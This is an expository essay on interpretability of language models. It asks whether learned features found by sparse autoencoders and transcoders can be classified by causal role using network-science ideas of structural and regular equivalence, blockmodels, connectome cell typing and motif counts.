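# Classifying a neural network's learned features by their causal role rather than by what activates them

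## Features, activation labels and causal roles

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network computes its outputs in terms of parts that people can understand. Since 2023, much of the work on language models has used *features* as those parts. A feature is a unit of the network's internal activity, usually a direction in its activation space, that is active on some inputs and inactive on most. A large model can yield millions of features, and researchers usually name each one after the text that activates it. They can also classify features by causal role, meaning what inside the network causes a feature to activate and what the feature then changes.

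Classifying features by what activates them and classifying them by their causal role can give different results. In an example from the May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, an informal bulletin from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, a model was asked "What is the color of grass?" and answered "Green". Two of the features active on the prompt both fire on the word "green" and related text, particularly computer code that mentions the colour, and both directly raise the probability of green-related words. They were also active on the same word of the prompt, at a similar depth in the network. Yet inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. This raises the questions of what kind of description would have distinguished the two features beforehand, and whether applying such descriptions to a whole dictionary of features would show anything new.

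### The residual stream and its neurons

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A series of layers then updates that list. Each layer has an attention part, whose "heads" move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a bank of neurons that processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, for layer $l$ and token position $t$:

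$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A layer "reads from" the stream when it takes the sum as input and "writes to" it when it adds a vector. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, for being the next token.

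Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, which makes them poor units for explaining what a network does. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons are probably due partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

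### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the activations $h$ from one place in the model, a vector of $d$ numbers, and rebuilds them from a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write the two steps as

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

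$$\tilde{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. The function $f$ keeps every entry of $z$ at zero or above; ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line, the decoder, turns $z$ back into a vector of the same length as $h$. Training minimises the gap between $\tilde{h}$ and $h$, typically with a penalty on the sum of the entries of $z$ so that the network uses only a few entries at a time. Some versions instead keep the largest few entries and set the rest to zero.

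Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and its value is the feature's activation. The full set of features for one place in the model is called a dictionary. Dictionaries are often 32 or more times as long as the vector they rebuild. At 32 times, a model with 768 numbers per token would get about 24,600 features for each place examined. Each feature has an encoder vector, its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines how strongly it activates on a given input, and a decoder vector, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is what it contributes to the rebuilt vector when active.

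Two groups brought the method to language models in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied it to several parts of a model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted a large set of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

### Where activation labels come from

The features in a dictionary come without labels, and there are too many for people to label by hand. According to the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret, many of them "boring" ones about syntax or particular tokens. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels.

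The procedure goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to neurons, before SAEs were common. They gave GPT-4 text snippets with a neuron's activation on each token and had it write a short explanation. Then they gave GPT-4 only the explanation and some text, and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly.

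SAE researchers adopted the scheme and made it cheaper. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded feature activations over 10 million tokens of text. To label each feature, they gave a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens with the activating tokens emphasised. This cost about $200 per million features. Labels written from the strongest activations alone tend to be clear but too narrow, while labels written from an even spread of activation strengths can be too vague to be useful. Paulo and colleagues also replaced token-by-token guessing with easier tests. In "detection", a second model reads the label and a snippet and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the snippet. In "fuzzing", some tokens in the snippet are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right place.

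This is still the standard procedure at the end of 2026, with refinements. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, the labelling model receives up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. A different model then has to distinguish snippets that activate the feature from snippets that don't, including hard cases in which a similar feature fires.

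The scores deserve some caution even as measures of how well a label predicts activation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of text, sample, labelling model and wording together changed scores more than the type of SAE did. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) took stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, and replaced the judging model with a rule that only counts the marked tokens. Given the number of marks in the inactive snippets, the rule was right 96.9% of the time (averaged over active and inactive snippets), against 83.8% for the language models that were given the label. Labels still carry some information about activation. On text without such cues, one scorer's guesses correlated with true activations at 0.331 when it was given the right label and at 0.013 when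 it was given another feature's label.

Even perfect scores would concern only when a feature is active. OpenAI acknowledged this when it announced the 2023 work, giving the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or incrementing a count of sentences, and the activating text would be the same in both cases.

A partial remedy is to add an output label, which describes a feature by the tokens it makes more or less likely. A quick way to get one is to multiply the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix and list the highest-scoring tokens. Some features are easier to describe this way. Paulo and colleagues found one in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of input. However, this method captures only the feature's direct effect on the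 output, not its effects through later features, and the two "green" features had matching output labels as well.

Some newer methods bypass individual features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes autoencoders that generate a written explanation of an activation.

### Transcoders and links between layers

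Describing what a feature does downstream requires connecting it to other features, which is awkward with SAEs. An SAE feature just before an MLP influences one just after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the influence changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an early feature for Polish surnames. Even if a researcher shows that it activates a later feature on one sentence, English surnames might also activate that later feature, and Polish surnames might not activate it in another sentence.

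A transcoder avoids the problem by standing in for the MLP. It has the same encoder and decoder equations as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's *output*:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

Here $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $\lambda$ sets the price of using many features. The nonlinear step now sits inside the features themselves, and between one transcoder and the next there is only addition, apart from what attention heads carry between positions. The direct contribution of feature $i$ in layer $l$ to feature $i'$ in a later layer $l'$, at the same token, is therefore a simple product:

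$$z^{(l,i)}(x) \cdot \left( f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')} \right)$$

The first factor is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the input. The factor in brackets is the product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. This factor, called a virtual weight, is the same for every input, so one can compute it without running any text. A feature's incoming and outgoing connection strengths together make up its connection profile. The formula also shows how features with similar activations can have different effects. What activates a feature depends on its encoder vector, while its later effects depend on its decoder vector, and the training objective doesn't require features that match on one vector to match on the other.

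Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. When Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 of each without knowing which was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

Anthropic's researchers use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced it for tracing circuits in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), partly because ordinary transcoders produce long chains of near-duplicate features. On a prompt about capital cities, one chain had seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at the first layer. But the simplified circuit may differ from the model's own. If the model does build up "Copenhagen" step by step, the cross-layer transcoder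 hides those steps.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which of the general connections described by virtual weights matter on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method, and Hanna and colleagues later released an open-source version. In one of the original examples, a small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales its activations. These stay fixed from here on.
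2. Put transcoder features in place of every MLP. On their own they are a rough substitute: with the largest dictionary for this small model, the most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. So add an error term wherever the features miss the true MLP output. The result then reproduces the original exactly on this prompt.
3. Create a node for each token of the prompt, for each active feature at each position, for each error term and for the likeliest next tokens.
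4. Compute the edges. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has weight $A_{s \rightarrow t} = a_s w_{s \rightarrow t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \rightarrow t}$ adds up all the paths between the two, both straight along the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads. Everything between features is now linear, so the edges into a feature sum to the input that activates it.
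5. Prune the graph. Rescale the absolute edge weights so that those entering each node sum to one, and call the resulting matrix $A$. Then $A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$ gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. Keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and gives up about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

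In the pruned graph for "DAG", paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying each word's first letter, and on to features for saying "DAG". Researchers then label the nodes, often merging similar ones into "supernodes".

The method leaves much unexplained. It holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph cannot show why the model attended where it did. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this answer back to the earlier "Sally" but does not show how the model picked out that word. Error terms are also unexplained, and inactive features are omitted by default, even when suppressing one of them produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30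 million features and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Ablation, steering and causal role

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so researchers test it by intervening in the original model. Ablation sets a feature to zero during a run. Steering raises or lowers a feature's activation by multiplying it or adding a fixed amount. The inhibition in the "green" experiment was steering with a negative factor, which is a stronger intervention than ablation because it removes the feature's contribution and also pushes in the opposite direction. A changed answer therefore shows that the model is sensitive to that direction, but not necessarily that the answer normally depends on the feature.

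Ameisen and colleagues used ablation to check how far their graphs can be trusted. They compared one feature's influence on another, as given by a graph, with the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after a disturbance, its effects across the whole substitute model resembled those in the original model, but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

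A feature's causal role consists of what causes it to activate and what it changes in later features and in the output. The texts that activate a feature are indirect evidence of what causes it to activate, since they show when those causes are present without identifying them. They provide no evidence about what the feature changes.

### Three claims that need different evidence

One argument for classifying features by causal role is that activation labels miss causal effects. The "green" pair is an example, but a single hand-picked pair cannot show how common the problem is. Measuring that requires intervening on many features and recording how often the label led to the wrong expectation. Researchers raised the concern soon after automated labelling began. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's explanations against both activating text and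 interventions, and Paulo and colleagues cite it as showing that the usual scores do not capture how well an explanation predicts an intervention's effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that relying on activation patterns alone may also miss features that have the output effect a researcher is looking for.

A feature's connections may not predict the effects of intervening on it any better than its activation label does. Connections can also be misleading, because two features may have a large virtual weight between them and never be active on the same text. Testing whether connections help requires comparing a predictor given only the labels with one given both the labels and the connections, on interventions whose results neither has seen. Anthropic ran a small test of this kind on look-alike features and reported a modest gain from adding connections.

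The most ambitious claim is that clusters built from connections reveal mechanisms nobody had named. Even if connections predict effects very well, the clusters could still match groups that anyone would form from the labels, such as all the features for naming a colour. To support the claim, a researcher would have to form the clusters without using the labels, find one whose members would not be grouped together by their labels, and show by intervention that those members do the same job. This requires a rule for when two features have the same role. The rule could require that they connect to the same features, or only to features of the same kind, and these two options can produce quite different clusters.

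## When two nodes in a network play the same role

Sociologists worked out both of these rules long before feature graphs existed. They wanted to define when two people hold the same position in a group, given only a record of who has ties with whom. Their definitions use only nodes and ties, so they apply equally well to features joined by virtual weights or by the edges of an attribution graph.

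### Structural, automorphic and regular equivalence

Let $A$ be a table of zeros and ones in which $A_{ij} = 1$ if an arrow runs from node $i$ to node $j$. Lorrain and White (1971), in *Structural Equivalence of Individuals in Social Networks*, gave the strictest definition. Nodes $i$ and $j$ are structurally equivalent if

$$A_{ik} = A_{jk} \quad \text{and} \quad A_{ki} = A_{kj} \quad \text{for every node } k$$

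Two nodes are structurally equivalent if they send arrows to exactly the same nodes and receive arrows from exactly the same nodes. Lorrain and White called such nodes "substitutable", since nothing in the pattern of ties distinguishes them. They also warned that most social networks contain no such pair until the analyst merges some types of tie. Lerner adds in the survey chapter *Role Assignments* that structurally equivalent nodes with any ties are at most two steps apart, because they share all their neighbours.

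Structural equivalence is too strict for the everyday idea of a role. Two doctors may deal with patients, nurses and suppliers in the same way, but they are structurally equivalent only if they have the same patients, nurses and suppliers. Borgatti and Everett (1989) use this example in *The Class of All Regular Equivalences* to motivate two looser definitions.

Automorphic equivalence depends on the exact shape of the network around each node, regardless of who the neighbours are. An automorphism is a relabelling $\phi$ of the nodes that preserves every arrow and every absence of an arrow, so that $A_{\phi(i)\phi(j)} = A_{ij}$ for all $i$ and $j$. Two nodes are automorphically equivalent if some automorphism maps one to the other. Everett and Borgatti (1988), in *Calculating role similarities*, present the resulting classes, called the "orbits" of the graph, as a natural generalisation of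 substitutability. Doctors in two separate clinics can be equivalent if the clinics have identical network structure. But a doctor with 2 nurses and 5 patients is not automorphically equivalent to one with 3 nurses and 11 patients, because automorphisms preserve the number of neighbours.

Regular equivalence ignores the numbers too. White and Reitz (1983), in *Graph and semigroup homomorphisms on networks of relations*, call a division of the nodes into classes regular if, whenever $a$ and $b$ are in the same class,

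- for every arrow $a \rightarrow c$ there is an arrow $b \rightarrow d$ with $d$ in the same class as $c$, and
- for every arrow $c \rightarrow a$ there is an arrow $d \rightarrow b$ with $d$ in the same class as $c$.

Both doctors now count as equivalent, because each has some patients and some nurses.

Structural equivalence implies automorphic equivalence, which in turn implies regular equivalence. If two nodes are structurally equivalent, swapping them and leaving everything else in place is an automorphism, so they are also automorphically equivalent. If an automorphism $\phi$ moves $a$ to $b$, then every arrow $a \rightarrow c$ has a matching arrow $b \rightarrow \phi(c)$, and $\phi(c)$ is in the same orbit as $c$. That is the condition for regularity, so the orbits form a regular partition. Neither implication holds in reverse. Lerner places "exact" or "equitable" partitions, which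 require equivalent nodes to have the same *number* of neighbours in each class, between automorphic and regular equivalence.

Unlike structural equivalence, regular equivalence is a condition on a whole partition, and the same graph usually has many partitions that satisfy it. Borgatti and Everett give a six-node example, which can be pictured as a director over two managers, with two workers under one manager and one under the other. If the ties have no direction, at least four partitions are regular. From coarsest to finest, they put everybody in one class, group people by rank, group only the two workers who share a manager, and put each person in a separate class. Borgatti and Everett thought that the three ranks captured the structure best, but the definition gives no reason to prefer them.

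Standard algorithms return the coarsest regular partition. They first divide the nodes into sources (nodes with no incoming arrows), sinks (nodes with no outgoing arrows) and the rest. They then split any class whose members have neighbours in different combinations of classes, and repeat until nothing changes. Lerner describes a version whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of edges. Finding a regular partition with a particular number of classes is much harder. For undirected graphs, deciding whether a regular partition with exactly $k$ classes exists is NP-complete for every $k$ of two or more, so no known algorithm is fast on all large graphs.

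### A worked example with cities and states

Take an invented network of seven features. An early layer has a "Dallas" feature and an "Oakland" feature. A middle layer has two "Texas" features and a "California" feature. A late layer has "say Austin" and "say Sacramento". The connection profiles of the middle features are:

| | from Dallas | from Oakland | to say Austin | to say Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
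| Texas 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Texas 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| California | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two Texas features have identical rows, so they are structurally equivalent. California shares no neighbour with either of them, so it isn't structurally equivalent to them. Nor is it automorphically equivalent, because a relabelling that exchanged Texas 1 with California would also have to exchange Dallas with Oakland, and Dallas feeds two features while Oakland feeds one. If Texas 2 were deleted, Texas 1 and California would be automorphically equivalent. Even with Texas 2 present, the partition into cities, states and capitals is regular. Every state feature reads from some city feature and writes to some capital feature, every city feature writes to some state feature, and every capital feature reads from some state feature. In this sense Texas and California have the same role, which is to turn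 a city into its state as a step towards naming the capital.

A "Texas football" feature might read from Dallas and write to a new late feature, "say Cowboys". It would have the same inputs as Texas 1 but a different output, so the two would not be structurally equivalent. A label based on activating text could easily miss this kind of difference.

Under regular equivalence, the coarsest partition groups the football feature with the states, because "say Cowboys" and "say Austin" are both endpoints in the wiring. The algorithm therefore returns the three layers, which the researcher already knew.

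The obvious remedy is to tell the algorithm at the start that capitals and teams are different kinds of output. That works for one step and then goes too far:

1. The football feature splits from the state features, because it writes to a team.
2. Dallas splits from Oakland, because only Dallas feeds a football feature.
3. The Texas features split from California, because they read from Dallas and California reads from Oakland.
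4. "Say Austin" splits from "say Sacramento".

Only Texas 1 and Texas 2 are still in the same class. One edge between Dallas and football, which has nothing to do with capitals, has broken the analogy between Texas and California. Exact regular equivalence is fragile because each split can cause others.

Lerner describes a variant called relative regular equivalence that avoids the cascade. It fixes a coarse set of kinds in advance and compares nodes only by the kinds their neighbours belong to. In the example, this amounts to merging the columns of the profile table:

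| | from a city | to a capital | to a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Texas 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| California | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Texas football | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This gives the grouping that most people would want, but someone has to supply the kinds first. If the kinds come from activation labels or output labels, the clusters depend on those labels, and it is hard to argue that they reveal mechanisms nobody had named. If the kinds come from the wiring alone, the clusters may be no more informative than a list of layers. I expect any method that looks for analogous features to face some version of this problem.

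### Blockmodels and communities

A blockmodel summarizes a network by its classes. To build one, a researcher reorders the rows and columns of $A$ so that members of the same class are next to each other, which divides the table into rectangles, or blocks. A smaller "image" table then records which classes have ties to which. In the seven-feature network, the image of the regular partition is city → state → capital.

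As Borgatti and Everett explain in a later paper, *Regular blockmodels of multiway, multimode matrices* (1992), structural equivalence produces blocks that are all ones or all zeros, while regular equivalence also allows blocks with at least one 1 in every row and every column. A regular block can therefore be nearly empty. If a model had fifty state features and fifty capital features, with one connection from each state to its own capital, the block would be regular even though only 50 of its 2,500 cells (2%) were ones.

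White and Reitz point out that no choice of density cutoffs for calling a block "connected" defines regular equivalence. A researcher who uses this common shortcut will find groups with many shared neighbours and may discard the one-to-one pattern that makes fifty features analogous.

The stochastic block model replaces exact rules with probabilities. Each node $i$ belongs to one of $q$ groups, $g_i$, and the chance of an arrow from $i$ to $j$ depends only on their groups. For a directed graph without self-loops, the probability of the whole network is

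$$P(A \mid g, p) = \prod_{i \neq j} p_{g_i g_j}^{A_{ij}} \left(1 - p_{g_i g_j}\right)^{1 - A_{ij}}$$

Here $p_{rs}$ is the probability of an arrow from a node in group $r$ to a node in group $s$. Fitting the model means finding the groups and probabilities that best explain the observed arrows. Because the model allows for some randomness, a missing or spurious arrow does not by itself break up a group. The survey *Role Discovery in Networks* (2014) also covers mixed-membership versions, in which a node can have several roles. These versions could suit features that do different things in different contexts.

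Nodes in the same group of this model are "stochastically equivalent", and reviews disagree about what that softens. *Different approaches to community detection* (2017) calls it a relaxation of regular equivalence, while *A survey of statistical network models* (2009) ties blockmodels to structural equivalence. The second reading fits the formula better. As *A Review of Stochastic Block Models and Extensions for Graph Clustering* (2019) puts it, two nodes in a group must have the same probability of connecting to any given third node. If Texas connects to "say Austin" with near certainty and California almost never does, they belong in different groups. (With sparse data the model may pool them anyway, because one tie each is weak evidence of a difference.)

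Both kinds of role differ from a community, which in network science usually means a set of nodes with many links to each other and few to the rest. The stochastic block model does not require the nodes in a group to be densely linked. *Community detection in networks* (2016) describes "disassortative" networks, in which links are more likely between groups than inside them. *The many facets of community detection in complex networks* (2016) gives an extreme case of two sets of nodes with links only between them.

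Feature graphs resemble this extreme case because features in the same layer do not connect to each other. A search for communities in the toy network would put Dallas, the Texas features, football, "say Austin" and "say Cowboys" in one community and Oakland, California and "say Sacramento" in another. These communities are topics or pathways. They can help someone read a graph, but each contains features that do quite different jobs.

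*An Optimization-based Approach To Node Role Discovery in Networks* (2023) separates roles from communities with a benchmark of random graphs in which every community contains the same set of roles. Two nodes have the same role if they are in the same class of the coarsest equitable partition of the *expected* adjacency matrix. In the paper's illustration, standard block-model inference would ideally return six blocks, one for each combination of community and role. Community detection merges blocks that share a community, while role detection merges blocks that share a role. "Clustering the graph" can therefore mean finding blocks, communities, or roles.

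### Comparing connection profiles

Real features almost never have identical connections, so in practice researchers measure how similar their profiles are. Write each feature's connection profile as a vector $v$. The cosine similarity of two features is

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

which is 1 for profiles that point in the same direction and 0 for profiles with no overlap. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each profile's mean. A clustering algorithm then groups features with similar profiles, for instance by repeatedly merging the closest pair.

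In the toy network with football included, each profile has five relevant entries. Some similarities to Texas 1 are:

| | cosine | correlation | cosine after merging neighbours by kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Texas football | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| California | 0 | −0.67 | 1 |

Clustering on raw profiles would merge Texas 1 with the football feature before merging it with California. An approximate version of structural equivalence should do this, because the football feature at least shares an input with Texas 1. But the result does not measure how similar the features' functions are.

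Borgatti and Everett make the same criticism of market research in their 1992 paper. Analysts who want to know which mustards compete record which brands each household owns, correlate the brands and cluster them. Borgatti and Everett say that this is exactly a structural blockmodel, and that it assumes people buy many brands of the type they like. A household is more likely to keep one yellow mustard and one Dijon. The correlations would then miss that two households can follow the same pattern without owning any brand in common, and that two yellow mustards can serve the same purpose even if few households own both.

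REGE, the best-known algorithm aimed at regular equivalence, matches each neighbour of one node with the most suitable neighbour of the other. Since it searches for the coarsest regular partition, it puts every node in a single class whenever a graph has no sources or sinks. Borgatti and Everett's 1989 paper proposes an extension, REGE/A, which also requires equivalent nodes to agree on attributes that the user chooses, such as centrality. For features, an attribute could be the layer or an output label. The result then depends partly on the user's choice, as it did in the toy example.

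### What is different about feature graphs

The classic definitions mostly assume that an edge is either present or absent. In a feature graph, edges also have a direction, a strength and a sign, and the layers restrict which edges can exist. Each of these differences changes what it means for two nodes to have "the same connections".

Connections have a direction, so each feature's profile has two halves, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. A single similarity score can hide which half matches. Texas 1 and the football feature have an overall cosine of 0.5, the average of a perfect match on inputs and no match on outputs. A researcher studying downstream effects should compare the output halves separately.

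Transcoder features give a second reason to compare incoming and outgoing weights separately. With a ReLU encoder, doubling a feature's encoder vector and bias while halving its decoder vector leaves the function unchanged. The feature's incoming virtual weights double and its outgoing ones halve, so the cosine for each half stays the same but the cosine for the combined profile changes. The scale of each neighbouring feature is arbitrary in the same way and affects how much that neighbour counts, so comparisons need a convention, such as giving all decoder vectors the same length.

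Weights make exact equivalence practically impossible and make it unclear what a zero means. The 1992 paper distinguishes a measured zero from a missing value and shows that recoding one as the other can change the classes. In its example, data on which customers visit which restaurants gave two types of customer when a non-visit was left blank, and three when it counted as a relationship of its own. A missing edge in a pruned attribution graph is similarly ambiguous. The connection may not exist, it may have been too weak to keep, or the feature at the other end may have been inactive on that prompt.

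Signs separate features that promote something from features that suppress it. Suppose a feature reads from Dallas and inhibits "say Austin" with strength −1. Its output half has a cosine of −1 with that of Texas 1. If the researcher takes absolute values before computing the cosine, the two match perfectly. The researcher can avoid this by treating excitation and inhibition as separate types of tie, which the sociological definitions allow.

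Because layers are ordered, a feature in layer 5 can write to layer 6 but a feature in layer 8 cannot, so their connection profiles may differ for reasons unrelated to their roles. Regular equivalence is also sensitive to depth. In a graph without cycles, regularly equivalent nodes must have longest incoming paths of the same length, because each step back from one node needs a matching step back from the other. The same applies to outgoing paths. Lerner notes that on a simple directed path, the only regular partition puts every node in its own class. A chain of seven near-duplicate "Copenhagen" features would therefore count as seven different roles if nothing else fed into it or branched off.

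Which nodes a graph includes also affects which ones appear to play the same role. Lorrain and White thought it made little sense to analyse an arbitrary subset of a social system, since leaving people out could distort the pattern. In one of their examples, a hierarchy of five people generates 21 distinct types of direct and indirect relation, and removing one person leaves five types. Pruning an attribution graph carries a similar risk. Although it keeps the most influential nodes rather than an arbitrary subset, features could still appear to share a role only because the edges that distinguished them are gone.

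### Substitutes and analogues

Structural equivalence groups substitutes, which are features with the same causes and effects, like the two Texas features, whereas regular equivalence groups analogues, which do the same kind of thing to different content, like the Texas and California features. Any clustering of raw profiles that approximates structural equivalence also finds substitutes.

Substitutes and analogues call for different experiments. If Texas 1 and Texas 2 are substitutes, ablating one should remove only part of the push towards "Austin", and ablating both should remove all of it. This experiment can't test whether California is analogous to Texas, because California would probably be inactive on a prompt about Dallas. To test the analogy, a researcher could turn Texas down and California up and see whether the answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A cluster can pass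 one test and fail the other, so a report that its members "do the same job" should specify whether they are substitutes or analogues.

Substitutes and analogues also call for different data. Substitutes tend to be active together because they have the same causes, so a single attribution graph may contain both. Analogues may never appear in the same graph, so finding them requires combining graphs from many prompts or using virtual weights, which do not depend on a prompt.

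Clusters of substitutes are easier to verify than clusters of analogues but probably less surprising, because features with nearly the same inputs will often have similar activation labels already. Analogues are closer to what people usually mean by a mechanism, such as a general step for looking up the state a city is in, but finding them requires deciding which neighbours count as the same kind.

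### Neurons classified by their wiring

Neuroscientists have had to decide when two neurons play the same role in a connectome, a map of neurons and their synapses. In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015), Jonas and Kording built a model, related to the stochastic block model, in which the chance of a connection depends on the types of the two cells and the distance between them. It recovered known cell types in the mouse retina and predicted connections better than simpler algorithms did. However, the full method also used the position of each cell body and the spatial distribution of its synapses, so its success is not evidence that wiring alone is enough to identify cell types.

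In 2024, the connectome of an entire fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, allowed a tougher test. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues) compared it with an earlier partial map from a different fly. The researchers could match nearly all the neurons in the earlier map by shape, but they could not reliably find about a third of the cell types proposed from that map, because many of the boundaries between types were not consistent across the two flies.

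Schlegel and colleagues responded by redefining a cell type as a group of cells that are each more similar to cells in another brain than to any other cell in their own. This makes replication part of the definition. The equivalent for features would be to accept a role only if it reappears in a separately trained dictionary, which is a much stricter test than finding neat clusters in one dictionary.

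Another paper from the same project, *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* by Matsliah, Yu and colleagues (2024), describes each neuron in the fly's visual system by how many synapses it has with each cell type, rather than with each cell. This is equivalent to merging the columns in the Texas example. Two neurons that respond to different parts of the visual field can then count as the same type, even if they share few neighbours. The method needs provisional types to start from. Biologists could draw on decades of work on the shapes of these cells, but for a neural network's features, the closest thing to an existing catalogue is the set of labels based on what activates them.

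### Counting small wiring patterns

Another way to describe wiring is to count motifs, small patterns of connection that occur more often than chance would predict. Biologists introduced the method for gene networks and other biological circuits. For three nodes, one counts how often each of the 16 possible patterns of arrows occurs, then compares the counts with those in randomised graphs where each node keeps its original numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows.

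An analysis of 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, covering tasks from arithmetic to refusals, found one pattern over-represented in all of them: the feedforward loop, in which $A$ affects $C$ both directly and through $B$. On average, its count was 25.7 standard deviations higher than in randomised graphs that preserved the order of the layers. The overall motif profiles were very similar across types of task, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.998, although the strength of individual patterns varied.

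Each graph gets a single list of 16 scores, which describes the graph as a whole and would not change if the "Texas" and "say Austin" features exchanged names. Even counting how often a particular feature occupies each corner of a feedforward loop would reveal little about its role, because the counts don't record which features occupy the other corners. A feature that helps to name a capital and one that helps to refuse a request could have identical counts. Telling them apart requires knowing which features they connect to and how strongly.

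## What the weights show about a feature's role

Model components read from and write to the residual stream through fixed weights, so a researcher can compare a feature's encoder and decoder vectors with the rest of the model without running the model on any text. The embedding and unembedding matrices link the feature to tokens, the attention weights link it to attention heads, and comparison with other features' vectors gives the virtual weights between them. The links to tokens don't depend on activation labels, because the tokens' identities are already known.

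### Neurons sorted by what they write

Researchers first sorted neurons this way. A neuron in an older model such as GPT-2 has an input vector $w_{\text{in}}$, which determines what activates it, and an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, which it adds to the stream. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, multiplied each output vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ lists how much the neuron raises or lowers the logit of every token. They distinguished three types by the shape of this list:

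- A prediction neuron raises a small, coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and barely affects the others.
- A suppression neuron lowers such a set, for example the tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- A partition neuron splits the vocabulary in two, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't.

Simple statistics detect all three types. Prediction and suppression neurons have high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens have extreme values, and the skew shows whether those values are positive or negative. Partition neurons have high variance. These statistics don't depend on which tokens are involved, so a neuron that promotes years and one that promotes pronouns get the same type. The classification therefore groups analogues rather than substitutes, and it requires no labels.

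In five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layer onwards, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern.

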